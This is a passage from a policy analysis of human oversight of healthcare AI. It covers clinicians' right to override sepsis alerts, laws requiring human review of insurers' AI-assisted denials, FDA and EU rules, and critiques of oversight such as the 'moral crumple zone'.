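Hospitals also have reason to want control over overrides because they have to deal with the bad ones. A quality department can see that one unit dismisses far more accurate alerts than the others, which a nurse may not notice from her own patients alone. If the department cannot act on what it finds, later patients face the same risk.

The California Hospital Association and its allies made this argument central to their campaign against AB 2575, the vetoed California bill that would have barred retaliation for overrides. The association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), a letter to the Senate Labor Committee dated 18 June, warned of "a new protected class of workers" who could make subjective decisions without oversight, so long as they stayed within their scope of practice. Its twenty signatories included the state's medical association, its radiologists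 and pathologists, Kaiser Permanente, the health insurers' association and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates. The hospital association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), which gave hospitals talking points in July, said that under the bill a hospital could take no corrective action against a clinician who "wrongly overrides an accurate safety alert" and harms a patient.

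In its 18 August letter to the full Senate, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the coalition claimed that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override outputs "without review or supervision". It also claimed that employers would face liability for addressing a clinician's error through peer review, discipline or any other remedy.

The bill's supporters rejected both. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet from May, presents the bill as affirming an ability that clinicians already have. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, told Capitol Weekly in *Rage against the machine* (2026) that nurses and other providers "must still follow the standard of care". Carmen Comsti, the nurses' association's government relations director, added that nurses have a professional duty to speak up when they think something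 will not help a patient. On this view, an override often starts a conversation with a doctor, and supervision continues as before.

The enrolled text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, mostly supports Ortega on discipline. It barred only punishment based solely on an override, so employers could still act on a breach of the standard of care. Courts and licensing boards kept all their powers. In the hospitals' example, a nurse who carelessly dismissed an accurate alert would probably have breached the standard of care, and the hospital could have disciplined her for that even if the patient was unharmed.

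The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which used the April version, already described the ban as covering retaliation "based solely" on an override. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) shows that the duty to meet the standard of care was also in the June version.

The hospitals had a stronger argument about supervision, at least when it comes before the override. Under the bill, workers did not have to follow policies requiring them to "refrain from overriding" an output, and a rule that nurses must get a doctor's approval before departing from a sepsis protocol looks very much like such a policy. Hospitals would have had trouble enforcing it. Nothing in the text stopped a hospital from examining every override afterwards, asking for reasons or discussing a mistake with the person who made it. But the bill didn't define retaliation, and a cautious employer might have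 worried about where a stern discussion ended and punishment began.

The bill would also have stopped hospitals from punishing clinicians for a narrow set of overrides, those that are unwise but not negligent. A nurse might make a defensible decision that most of her colleagues would have made differently, and the hospital could not have punished her for that alone. Supporters wanted this result because clinicians who can be punished for a reasonable judgement that turns out badly will stop exercising judgement.

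The coalition weakened its case by insisting that nothing needed fixing. It told senators in its August letter that health professionals currently "retain full oversight and responsibility." That isn't true everywhere, since Melissa Beebe needed a doctor's approval to depart from an alert she knew was wrong. A hospital can reasonably argue that nurses should need approval, or that they already have full authority, but it can't argue both. The June letter's claim that AI raises cancer detection by 20 percent also does little to support limits on overrides, because it concerns doctors who use software to help them read scans and remain free to disagree with it.

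### When the average doesn't apply

The research since Meehl makes a good case for trusting a well-tested formula over a clinician's unaided judgment. It doesn't show that a hospital should require its staff to follow whatever tool it has bought.

A formula's average advantage over clinicians applies to cases like the ones used to test it. Beebe's patient had leukaemia, which disturbs the white blood cell count, a common ingredient of sepsis criteria. In a general hospital population, such a patient might be a rare exception, like Meehl's broken leg. On a cancer ward, half the patients could be like this, and a nurse could override the alert several times a week and be right every time. Meehl's warning against seeing too many exceptions depends on exceptions being rare, which varies with where the hospital uses the tool.

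Group averages can guide a decision about one person. The psychologist Gordon Allport denied this in the 1940s, arguing that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it is a fallacy to give a particular one of them an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Paul Meehl had a good answer. Someone forced to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver holding one bullet and another holding five, will take the first, even though the trigger will be pulled only once. But this reasoning depends on knowing the odds, and a hospital that has never tested an AI tool on its own patients doesn't know how accurate the tool's predictions are for them.

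A tool also has to be validated for its intended use. Suppose an insurer's software accurately predicts that patients like the stroke patient in the earlier example stay in rehabilitation for 14 days. Past stays partly reflect when insurers stopped paying, so an accurate prediction could still be little help in deciding how many days this patient needs. A sepsis tool could correctly identify sepsis in Hart's patient even if the protocol attached to it was wrong for her. Grove and colleagues compared predictions, but a nurse who accepts a prediction can still have good grounds to reject the treatment a hospital has tied to it.

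Formulas also have a less clear advantage in everyday diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that the rules doctors use to decide whether a patient has a particular disease are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". Rules that missed fewer cases usually did so by labelling more healthy people as possibly ill. No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients than doctors did in any comparison. The studies tested the rules on their own, so a doctor who used one as an aid might have done better than the rule or a doctor alone.

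Newer AI tools could strengthen the case for limiting overrides. A model that reads nursing notes as well as vital signs might find the catheter or the leukaemia diagnosis, leaving fewer facts that only the nurse knows. But anyone who wants to make such a tool's recommendations binding should first have to show that it does this on their wards. Until then, the record of other formulas on other questions is a reason to use the tool and take it seriously, but not to forbid clinicians from overriding it.

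### Requiring a reason and a review

Many hospitals already use, in part, a compromise between letting clinicians override the AI freely and making its recommendations binding. Clinicians can override a recommendation immediately, but they have to record why, and someone later checks a sample of these decisions against what happened to the patients. Hard stops, which block an order, are reserved for a short list of orders that are almost never right. One trial found that even these blocks can delay treatment that a patient needs.

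When clinicians must give a reason for an override, drop-down menus and compulsory comment boxes can produce useless answers, such as the single repeated letters that staff typed at the two Saudi hospitals. A better form would borrow from Meehl and have clinicians state the fact that the tool lacks and why it changes the answer. A clinician can type "Dialysis patient, fluid will go to her lungs" in a few seconds, and a reviewer can check it. Clinicians who have only a strong feeling should still be able to act on it, since experienced nurses are sometimes right before they can explain why, but reviewers would look at those cases first. In an emergency, clinicians can give the reason once the patient is stable.

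The reviewers should also examine some outputs that staff accepted. If a hospital investigates only overrides, agreeing with the software becomes the safe choice for anyone worried about their job, and the hospital never learns about the bad recommendations that staff followed. Reviewing both would also show whether a given nurse's overrides were better than the tool's recommendations, which neither she nor her manager can know from memory.

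Reviewing overrides can improve the software as well as the staff. If nurses give leukaemia as a reason for 30 overrides in a month, the hospital should change the alert on the cancer ward instead of asking them to correct it one patient at a time. California hospitals will soon have a legal reason to collect this information. From January 2027, another new state law, SB 503, will require them to monitor the effects of their clinical AI tools and deal with the problems they find, according to Holland & Knight.

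AB 2575 would have allowed most of this arrangement, because asking clinicians for a reason does not require them to defer to the AI. The federal Right to Override Act is harder to reconcile with it, because it bans sharing data about a named professional's overrides. Nurses have good reason to want that ban, since managers could use the records that reveal a dangerous habit to identify people who disagree too often. A review committee with as many frontline staff as managers, like the one the federal bill would create to advise on policy, would be a sensible place to keep the records.

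## The case for requiring a human to make the final decision

Nurses and hospitals argue about how far a clinician may depart from the software's recommendation. In health insurance, the concern is that software could refuse a request before any clinician has looked at it. Most insurers, and most US lawmakers who have acted on the problem, favour letting software sort requests, assist reviewers and approve care, but requiring a qualified person to make any adverse determination. In June 2025 dozens of insurers pledged through their trade association, AHIP, that medical professionals would keep reviewing every request refused on clinical grounds. They also promised to give at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time by 2027.

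Few politicians object to this requirement. Washington's SB 5395 passed both chambers without a vote against it. California's SB 1120 had no opposition when it left the Senate, according to its author's Senate office. The state medical association, which later opposed the nurses' AB 2575, sponsored SB 1120. Physicians had an obvious reason to like the bill, since it restrains the companies that refuse to pay for what physicians order.

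### Why approvals and denials get different treatment

If skilled reviewers are scarce, it makes sense to use their time on denials. An insurer that approves too much can find the pattern in its own accounts and tighten its criteria, but a patient who is wrongly denied care may be too ill to contest the decision.

Automatic approval can also free up that time. Suppose a physician has 40 hours a week to review 1,000 requests, or less than two and a half minutes each. If software approves the 700 clearest cases, the physician has eight minutes for each of the other 300, and 700 patients get their answer in seconds. But no state law discussed here would prevent the insurer from cutting the physician's hours instead and keeping the savings.

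Supporters also want a person to be accountable when care is denied. Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored the Washington law, argued in Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) that only physicians should be able to deny care, because they have sworn to do no harm. A licensing board can also discipline a physician, but not a program. The law, however, lets other licensed health professionals deny care too. It requires the denial notice to give the responsible clinician's credentials, board certifications and specialties, but not a name, so a patient's family may not learn who made the decision.

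A human reviewer can also consider facts about a patient that a prediction leaves out. A predicted stay of 14 days may be accurate for patients like the 80-year-old stroke patient as a group without accounting for the fact that she fell yesterday or lives alone up two flights of stairs. These facts are the insurance equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, and the reviewer can find them only by reading the therapy notes.

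### The Medicare Advantage rule

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued rule CMS-4201-F in April 2023, which has governed Medicare Advantage coverage since January 2024. Plans must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Where those are incomplete, a plan may write its own, but it must publish them and support them with widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature. In each decision on medical necessity, the plan must consider the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes.

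A companion regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a physician or another appropriate health professional with suitable expertise and a current licence to review any "partially or fully adverse" decision on medical necessity before the plan issues it. If the stroke patient's doctor requests 21 days and the plan grants 14, the decision is partially adverse because it refuses a week of care, even if the plan's letter calls it an approval.

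Insurers asked whether they could still use algorithms. CMS answered in a February 2024 memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), which covers both machine learning and fixed if-then rules. Plans may use either to help them decide. But a tool does not comply with the rule if it determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the individual patient's history, notes and physician's advice.

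The memo describes a case almost identical to the stroke patient's. A plan may use software to predict how long she will stay, but it may not end her coverage on that prediction alone. It must reassess her before sending the notice, and it may stop paying on medical grounds only if she no longer meets the criteria for that level of care. If she still meets them on day 14, the prediction was wrong in her case and coverage should continue.

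That standard is demanding on paper, but the word "alone" weakens it. A plan may still use the prediction to decide when to reassess her, and the reviewer may see the 14-day figure before opening the notes. CMS later proposed further limits on AI in these plans but left them out of its final rule for 2026, as Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Rule Fails to Put Restrictions on Medicare Advantage Plans’ AI Use* (2025) reported. The 2023 rule remained in place.

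### What the states require

California's SB 1120 has applied since January 2025, and other states have borrowed heavily from it. It covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer cannot avoid the law by using fixed rules instead of AI. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or health professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Existing law already gave these decisions to competent licensed professionals, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The bill mainly added conditions on the software, including protection against discrimination and periodic checks of how the tool performs. The law appears to cover reviews before, during and after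 treatment, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) took effect on 11 June 2026. It expressly allows algorithms to approve requests but forbids them to deny care for lack of medical necessity without human review. The law defines AI as machine learning and related technologies. AI may not base its output solely on group data, and the insurance commissioner may audit insurers' policies on its use. Insurers must also report the percentage of their denials made with the help of AI, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The legislature said it wanted to extend these protections to Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, "as soon as feasible".

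The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the start of July 2026, takes a different approach and doesn't mention AI. It requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each medical-necessity denial, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That wording covers a neural network, a checklist or a junior nurse's note, and it won't go out of date when the technology changes. But it also sends a great many denials to one office, where they are likely to be signed in a hurry.

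The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) uses nearly the same language and takes effect in January 2027. It doesn't expressly require the person who makes the first denial to hold a licence, but that person must know the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. When a physician appeals, licensed physicians, or pharmacists in disputes over drugs, review the appeal.

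| Rule | Who must handle a denial | Must the reviewer consider the individual record? | May software approve care by itself? | Audit or minimum review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other suitable licensed professional reviews it first | Yes | Not barred | Annual review of utilisation policies; no minimum time |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or professional competent in the clinical issues | Yes | Not expressly barred | State inspection and periodic checks of the tool; no minimum time |
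| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or health professional within their scope of practice | Yes | Yes, expressly | State may audit AI policies, and insurer checks the tool; no minimum time |
| Utah SB 319 (from January 2027) | Someone who knows the condition or consults a specialist | Not expressly | Not barred | Neither |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Must review each denial individually; record not mentioned | Not barred | Neither |

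Texas went further than any of these. Its SB 815 prohibits the use of AI to make adverse determinations, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), and the ban covers decisions that an automated system makes only in part. An insurer whose software drafts a denial for a doctor to sign might therefore violate the law in Texas, though the practice would probably be legal in most other states.

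Iowa's law, in force since July 2026, allows AI in the initial review but not as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading care. Nebraska also has a "sole basis" rule. Alabama's took effect in October 2026, and Georgia's and Colorado's will follow in January 2027, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Maryland's insurers must tell the state each quarter whether they used AI or other software in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care*.

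### When a signature is enough

Suppose an insurer's screen shows a physician the software's prediction, a finished denial letter and an "approve letter" button. The physician glances at the prediction and clicks. AI was not the sole basis for the denial, because a licensed person also agreed to it. The word "solely" similarly weakened California's protection for nurses by letting an employer cite a second reason.

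Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned in KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a person only to sign off on whatever the AI proposed. California and Washington also require reviewers to consider the individual patient, so a physician who signs off without opening the notes breaks the law in those states. But someone has to prove that the physician did so, and the patient sees only the denial letter.

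The insurer's computers may well have recorded that the physician had the file open for six seconds. None of the five rules in the table expressly requires the insurer to publish that figure or give it to the patient. The rules on timing instead encourage fast decisions. Washington gives insurers three calendar days, excluding holidays, to answer a standard electronic request and one day for an urgent one. Utah will allow seven days for a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one, once the insurer has the information it needs. Patients need these deadlines, but they limit the wait without setting a minimum time for the review. Utah will also require insurers to report the average and median time they take to decide, which includes time spent in a queue.

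Requiring reviewers to write down which facts in the patient's record fail which criterion would be better than setting a legal minimum review time, such as five minutes. A minimum time would be easy to check, but reviewers could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it, and some proper denials take less than a minute. CMS's insistence on reassessment almost implies a requirement for written reasons. Regulators could compare those reasons with the record and count how often reviewers depart from the software, a figure that has come up in litigation over insurers' reviewers.

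Insurers can also avoid human review altogether in some cases, because these state rules mostly apply to denials based on medical necessity. If software rejects a request because a form is missing or the plan doesn't cover the service, the insurer may not need a clinician to review it. Some of those rejections are sensible, but a missing therapy note can keep a patient out of rehabilitation just as a medical judgement can. An insurer that wanted fewer human reviews would therefore have a reason to ask for more paperwork.

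### Whether federal law displaces the state rules

No federal AI statute had displaced these state laws by early December 2026, but the Trump administration's AI Framework calls for a national policy that would override many state AI laws. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* warns that this could nullify the protections for insured patients. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state statute, but NHeLP, a legal advocacy group for people on low incomes, suggests in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that some states may withdraw their rules for fear of a lawsuit.

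Older federal laws already prevent the state rules from protecting many patients. The Medicare statute overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, except on licensing and solvency. If the stroke patient lives in Seattle, she therefore depends on CMS's rule, not SB 5395. Many employers also pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules* explains that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, usually shields these self-insured plans from state insurance law but still requires a "full and fair" review of claims. Two colleagues with the same insurer's logo on their cards can therefore have different rights, depending on whether the insurer or the employer pays for their care.

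Arizona's technology-neutral wording might be more likely to survive a federal law that displaced state "AI laws." Such a law would more easily apply to Washington's provisions on AI than to Arizona's sentence about what a medical director must do, though much would depend on how Congress wrote it.

### Bedside tools and the FDA's test

For software at the bedside, US federal law asks whether a clinician could check the recommendation. The answer helps decide whether the product is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under a 2016 statute, decision software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

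- it does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it enables that professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised January 2026), explains how to meet the last condition. The developer should describe in plain language the tool's purpose, the patients it suits, the data it needs, how its logic works and how well it performed in testing. The clinician should also be able to see which patient facts the recommendation used and which were missing. A fixed-rule reminder that shows a blood pressure reading, the threshold and the guideline behind it meets the condition fairly easily, and much more easily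 than a machine-learning score with no explanation.

Software used in emergencies is also more likely to be regulated as a device, because the clinician may have no time to review its recommendation. A sepsis alarm like the one Adam Hart faced would therefore usually be a device. Under the 2026 revision of the guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software merely because it offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

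The FDA's test applies to the product and doesn't give the clinician any power. A program can explain its reasoning clearly in a hospital that forbids nurses to act on their doubts. The test also doesn't require anyone to read the explanation. For software that passes, the clinician's ability to check the reasoning replaces the regulator's review, so a patient whose doctor never checks may have neither safeguard.

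The test also leaves out much of the software in dispute. The same statute excludes administrative functions such as processing claims and determining eligibility for benefits, and an acuity score used only for staffing is not a treatment recommendation. State law fills some of this gap in patient care. California's AB 1979, for example, will bar AI from independently performing licensed clinical functions.

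### Europe's rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a design rule, requiring developers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither article requires a person to approve each output in a hospital.

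These duties do not apply yet, and in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as many medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage, public authorities' decisions on eligibility for health services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A private insurer's decision to stop paying for a hospital stay doesn't clearly fall under any of these.

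The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and is closer to the American insurance rules. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but these are narrower when the decision uses health data. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

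If any signature counted as human involvement, the "solely" rule would be as easy to satisfy in Europe as in Iowa. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that require the involvement to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor credit score, and she wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA replied that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that referred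 the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also saw that under SCHUFA's reading, applicants would usually get no explanation of their score, because the agency wouldn't have to give one and the lender usually couldn't.

The Court's reasoning about the credit agency and the lender could also apply to a company that sells length-of-stay predictions and a health insurer that uses them. If the insurer's reviewers end coverage on the predicted day in nearly every case, a European court could treat the prediction as the decision. The Court didn't specify how much reliance is too much, and it has not applied this reasoning to a hospital stay. But its test depends on how the reviewers use the predictions, so an insurer could not satisfy it just by adding a reviewer's signature.

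## The case that human oversight alone does not protect patients

Sceptics of human oversight doubt that it would protect patients well even if lawmakers closed every loophole in the rules on human review, so that each reviewer opened the file, read the notes and had real power to overrule the software. Reviewers would still need to be able to tell when the software is wrong, and few lawmakers have checked whether they can.

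Ben Green makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular output. That covers a nurse who may override an alert and a physician who reviews an insurer's denial.

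A token signature can satisfy the "solely" rules. The "meaningful" ones are more demanding, because reviewers must have authority to disagree, understand how the tool works and weigh all the relevant information. Green found evidence against relying on any of these:

- **Authority to disagree.** US judges who saw risk scores often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.
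- **Understanding the tool.** In some experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong.
- **Weighing everything.** In simulated cases, judges and law students who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations.

Organisations also tend to buy software because it does some task better than their staff, and then rely on the same staff to catch its mistakes. Staff may find it harder to judge whether a prediction is right than to make one themselves.

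Most of this evidence comes from courts, police forces and laboratories, and it applies to some parts of health care better than others. A nurse can examine the patient and find information the software lacks, as Adam Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter. An insurer's reviewer works from a file, much as a judge does, so Green's doubts apply more strongly to insurance reviews. The evidence from outside health care is also mixed. Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

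Like Green, Meehl's followers think people override formulas badly, but they conclude that staff should do it less. Green blames the organisation that deployed the tool. On this view, if software needs frequent overrides to be safe, its owner should improve it or stop using it. By that reasoning, UC Davis should have fixed the sepsis alert for leukaemia patients, or removed it from the cancer ward, before arguing about whether Melissa Beebe could dismiss it.

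### The moral crumple zone

Green also argues that oversight policies make weak tools look safe and shift the blame to frontline staff. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The technology companies blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it.

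One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and managers had left a recurring blockage unrepaired for weeks. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish objects that much of the public account covered only those mistakes.

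A sepsis alert can put a nurse in a similar position. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, a machine-learning tool. When researchers tested it at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and fired in 18 percent of all hospital stays, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. If 70 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, a model with those rates would flag 180 patients, only about 23 of them with sepsis, and miss the other 47 sepsis cases. Nurses would soon learn that about seven in eight alerts were false.

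Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert, and this time the patient has sepsis. The audit log records her name and when she dismissed it. A week later another patient deteriorates without any alert, and investigators ask why she didn't notice sooner. She didn't choose the model, the threshold at which it fires, or how many patients she would have that night. Other people made those decisions months earlier, and the patient's record doesn't include them.

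A nurse who dismissed every alert without reading it, despite having time to, would still deserve some of the blame. The model may perform better at other hospitals, though a nurse there could still be the easiest person to blame for its remaining mistakes. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* were unsure who would be held responsible for harm: the clinician who accepted the recommendation, the hospital, the developer or the regulator.

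### Evidence before a tool goes live

Green would keep people involved, but before an agency could use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the algorithm in a public report and get the report approved by the public or an elected body. Some uses would be banned however accurate the software was. For the rest, the software's role would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the software has performed in testing. The health care examples below are hypothetical.

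| Need for judgement | Is the tool trustworthy? | Who should decide, according to Green | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Mainly or only the software | Adding up a standard score from charted vital signs |
| Low | No | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Forecasting tomorrow's admissions with an untested model |
| High | Yes | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Treating possible sepsis with a well-tested alert |
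| High | No | People alone | Ending a rehabilitation stay, when the only tool is an untested prediction |

The agency would need evidence that people decide better with the software than without it, as well as evidence that the software is accurate. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners. A hospital could then compare wards that have a sepsis alert with wards that don't, counting deaths, transfers to intensive care and unnecessary antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a similar standard for high-risk tools. Tests would cover clinicians' responses and patients' outcomes as well as the model, and a plan for withdrawing the tool would be in place before it goes live.

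Few products have met a standard like this. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025 through its 510(k) route. This route requires a maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The researchers linked only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and found only three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission. Their search could have missed trials that hospitals ran independently. Radiology products made up 78 percent of the devices, and for some of these, such as software that sharpens a scan, a trial measuring deaths would make little sense. But the count leaves out insurers' predictions and staffing scores, which usually need no clearance.

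Hospitals run their own tests, but the quality varies widely. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health-system leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations using outside vendors' AI, 92 percent said they evaluated it, but only 44 percent of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow functioned, while others meant tracking accuracy and bias over time.

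Green designed the plan for public approval for government agencies, and a city council is unlikely to vote on a private hospital's sepsis alert. But regulators and insurers could apply the same pressure. The researchers who counted the FDA devices want makers to register trials before clearance, and Medicare and other insurers to tie payment to proven benefit. The payment rule would give hospitals a financial reason to ask for evidence before they buy.

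### After the launch

A tool that passes its tests can still go wrong later, as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a tool may stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital or for one group of patients. Monitoring therefore has to cover individual hospitals and patient groups, and a sudden rise in overrides on one ward may be the earliest sign of a problem. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how staff at one NHS trust studied cases in which clinicians disagreed with its fracture-detection AI, then used what they learned to write a checklist for later projects.

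This kind of follow-up may be rare. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short news article by a physician, describes a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but no study reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch.

The article's headline goes further than that finding. A hospital may have an oversight mechanism that its researchers never wrote about, especially if their paper was mainly about building the tool. Yesil does not name the review or explain how the 12 studies were chosen, so the finding does not reliably show how many hospitals lack oversight.

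Continuing oversight is possible. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent inside a health record system whose developers combined technical monitoring, live feedback from clinicians, controlled experiments and cost tracking. They wrote that the governance of clinical AI had been discussed plenty in theory but that working examples were rare. They knew of no earlier published example that combined all the parts of their system.

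### Who can stop the tool tonight?

No test covers every patient. Hart's patient needed someone to refuse the fluids within minutes, and a better validation study the following year would not have helped her. Green's scheme allows for this by leaving decisions that need a lot of individual judgement mainly to people. Sceptics of human oversight therefore also need clinicians to be able to override the AI, at least for the patient in front of them.

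The right to override an AI recommendation doesn't include the power to switch off a faulty tool for everyone. In the radiology example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers can suspend or restrict the software. That is sensible, but few of them are likely to be at work if an update makes a sepsis alert misfire at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. A hospital needs someone on call who can turn the alert off, and a plan for how the wards will manage without it. Nurses have to be free to ignore the alert until that person responds.

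Weak oversight may be better than none, but it can leave patients worse off if it leads a regulator to accept worse software. Suppose an insurer's software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 requests. The insurer's reviewers correct 20 of them and add five of their own, leaving 85, so patients are better off with the reviewers. But if the regulator accepts software that makes 150 mistakes because reviewers are there to check it, and they again correct a fifth and add five, 125 remain. That is 25 more than the original software would have made with no reviewers.

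Green gives an example of this kind of reassurance. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a criminal risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, despite concerns about its accuracy and fairness, partly because the judges kept their discretion. Green does not show how often organisations would have rejected a tool if they could not point to a human reviewer. If an insurer would have bought the same software anyway, dismissing the reviewers makes its patients worse off. It is better to keep the reviewers but not treat their presence as evidence that the software is safe.

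### Liability and the right to override

Sceptics and nurses' unions agree that companies and hospitals should not escape liability by blaming the clinician who used the tool. AB 2575's clause on superseding causes would have served both groups. In Britain, a national commission on regulating healthcare AI made 44 recommendations in September 2026, including that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers clearly allocate responsibility, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Such contracts would help settle what each organisation must do, but a nurse is not a party to them and could still be blamed.

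Hospitals have made an argument that also supports the sceptics. In *CHA Position*, a May letter to legislators, Mark Farouk (2026) opposed an earlier version of AB 1979 on behalf of the California Hospital Association. That version would have required hospitals to "ensure" that licensed professionals exercised independent judgement. Farouk called this duty "structurally unenforceable" because only the individual practitioner can exercise that judgement or fail to.

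Farouk was right that a hospital cannot control a doctor's independent judgement. But then it cannot offer that judgement as a guarantee of safety either, and the same letter reassured legislators that AI tools preserve "clinician oversight and accountability". He complained of an "accountability mismatch" in which the institution answers for something only the clinician controls. In the moral crumple zone, the clinician answers for things the institution controls. These include which tools the hospital buys, when their alerts fire, how many patients each nurse has and whether staff get into trouble for disagreeing. Legislators could write enforceable duties about all of these.

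Unions and sceptics disagree about how much a right to override would achieve. Unions say it lets the person who spots a mistake prevent the harm. Sceptics point out that somebody has to spot the mistake first, so the right does little for a patient whose overworked nurse has no reason to doubt a reassuring score. It could even make the nurse easier to blame, since the hospital can show that she was free to disagree. Nurses would at least have learned each tool's known weaknesses under the disclosure duties that legislators cut from AB 2575.

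## Whether clinicians notice when the AI is wrong

All four positions on who should make the final decision depend on how often clinicians notice that an AI output is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians advice known to be wrong and measuring how many follow it.

### When patients' results contradict the label

Some faults show up only over many patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would spot such a fault from the results of their own treatments. In two experiments, 223 physicians imagined using a drug still in development to treat an invented disease. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The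 labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

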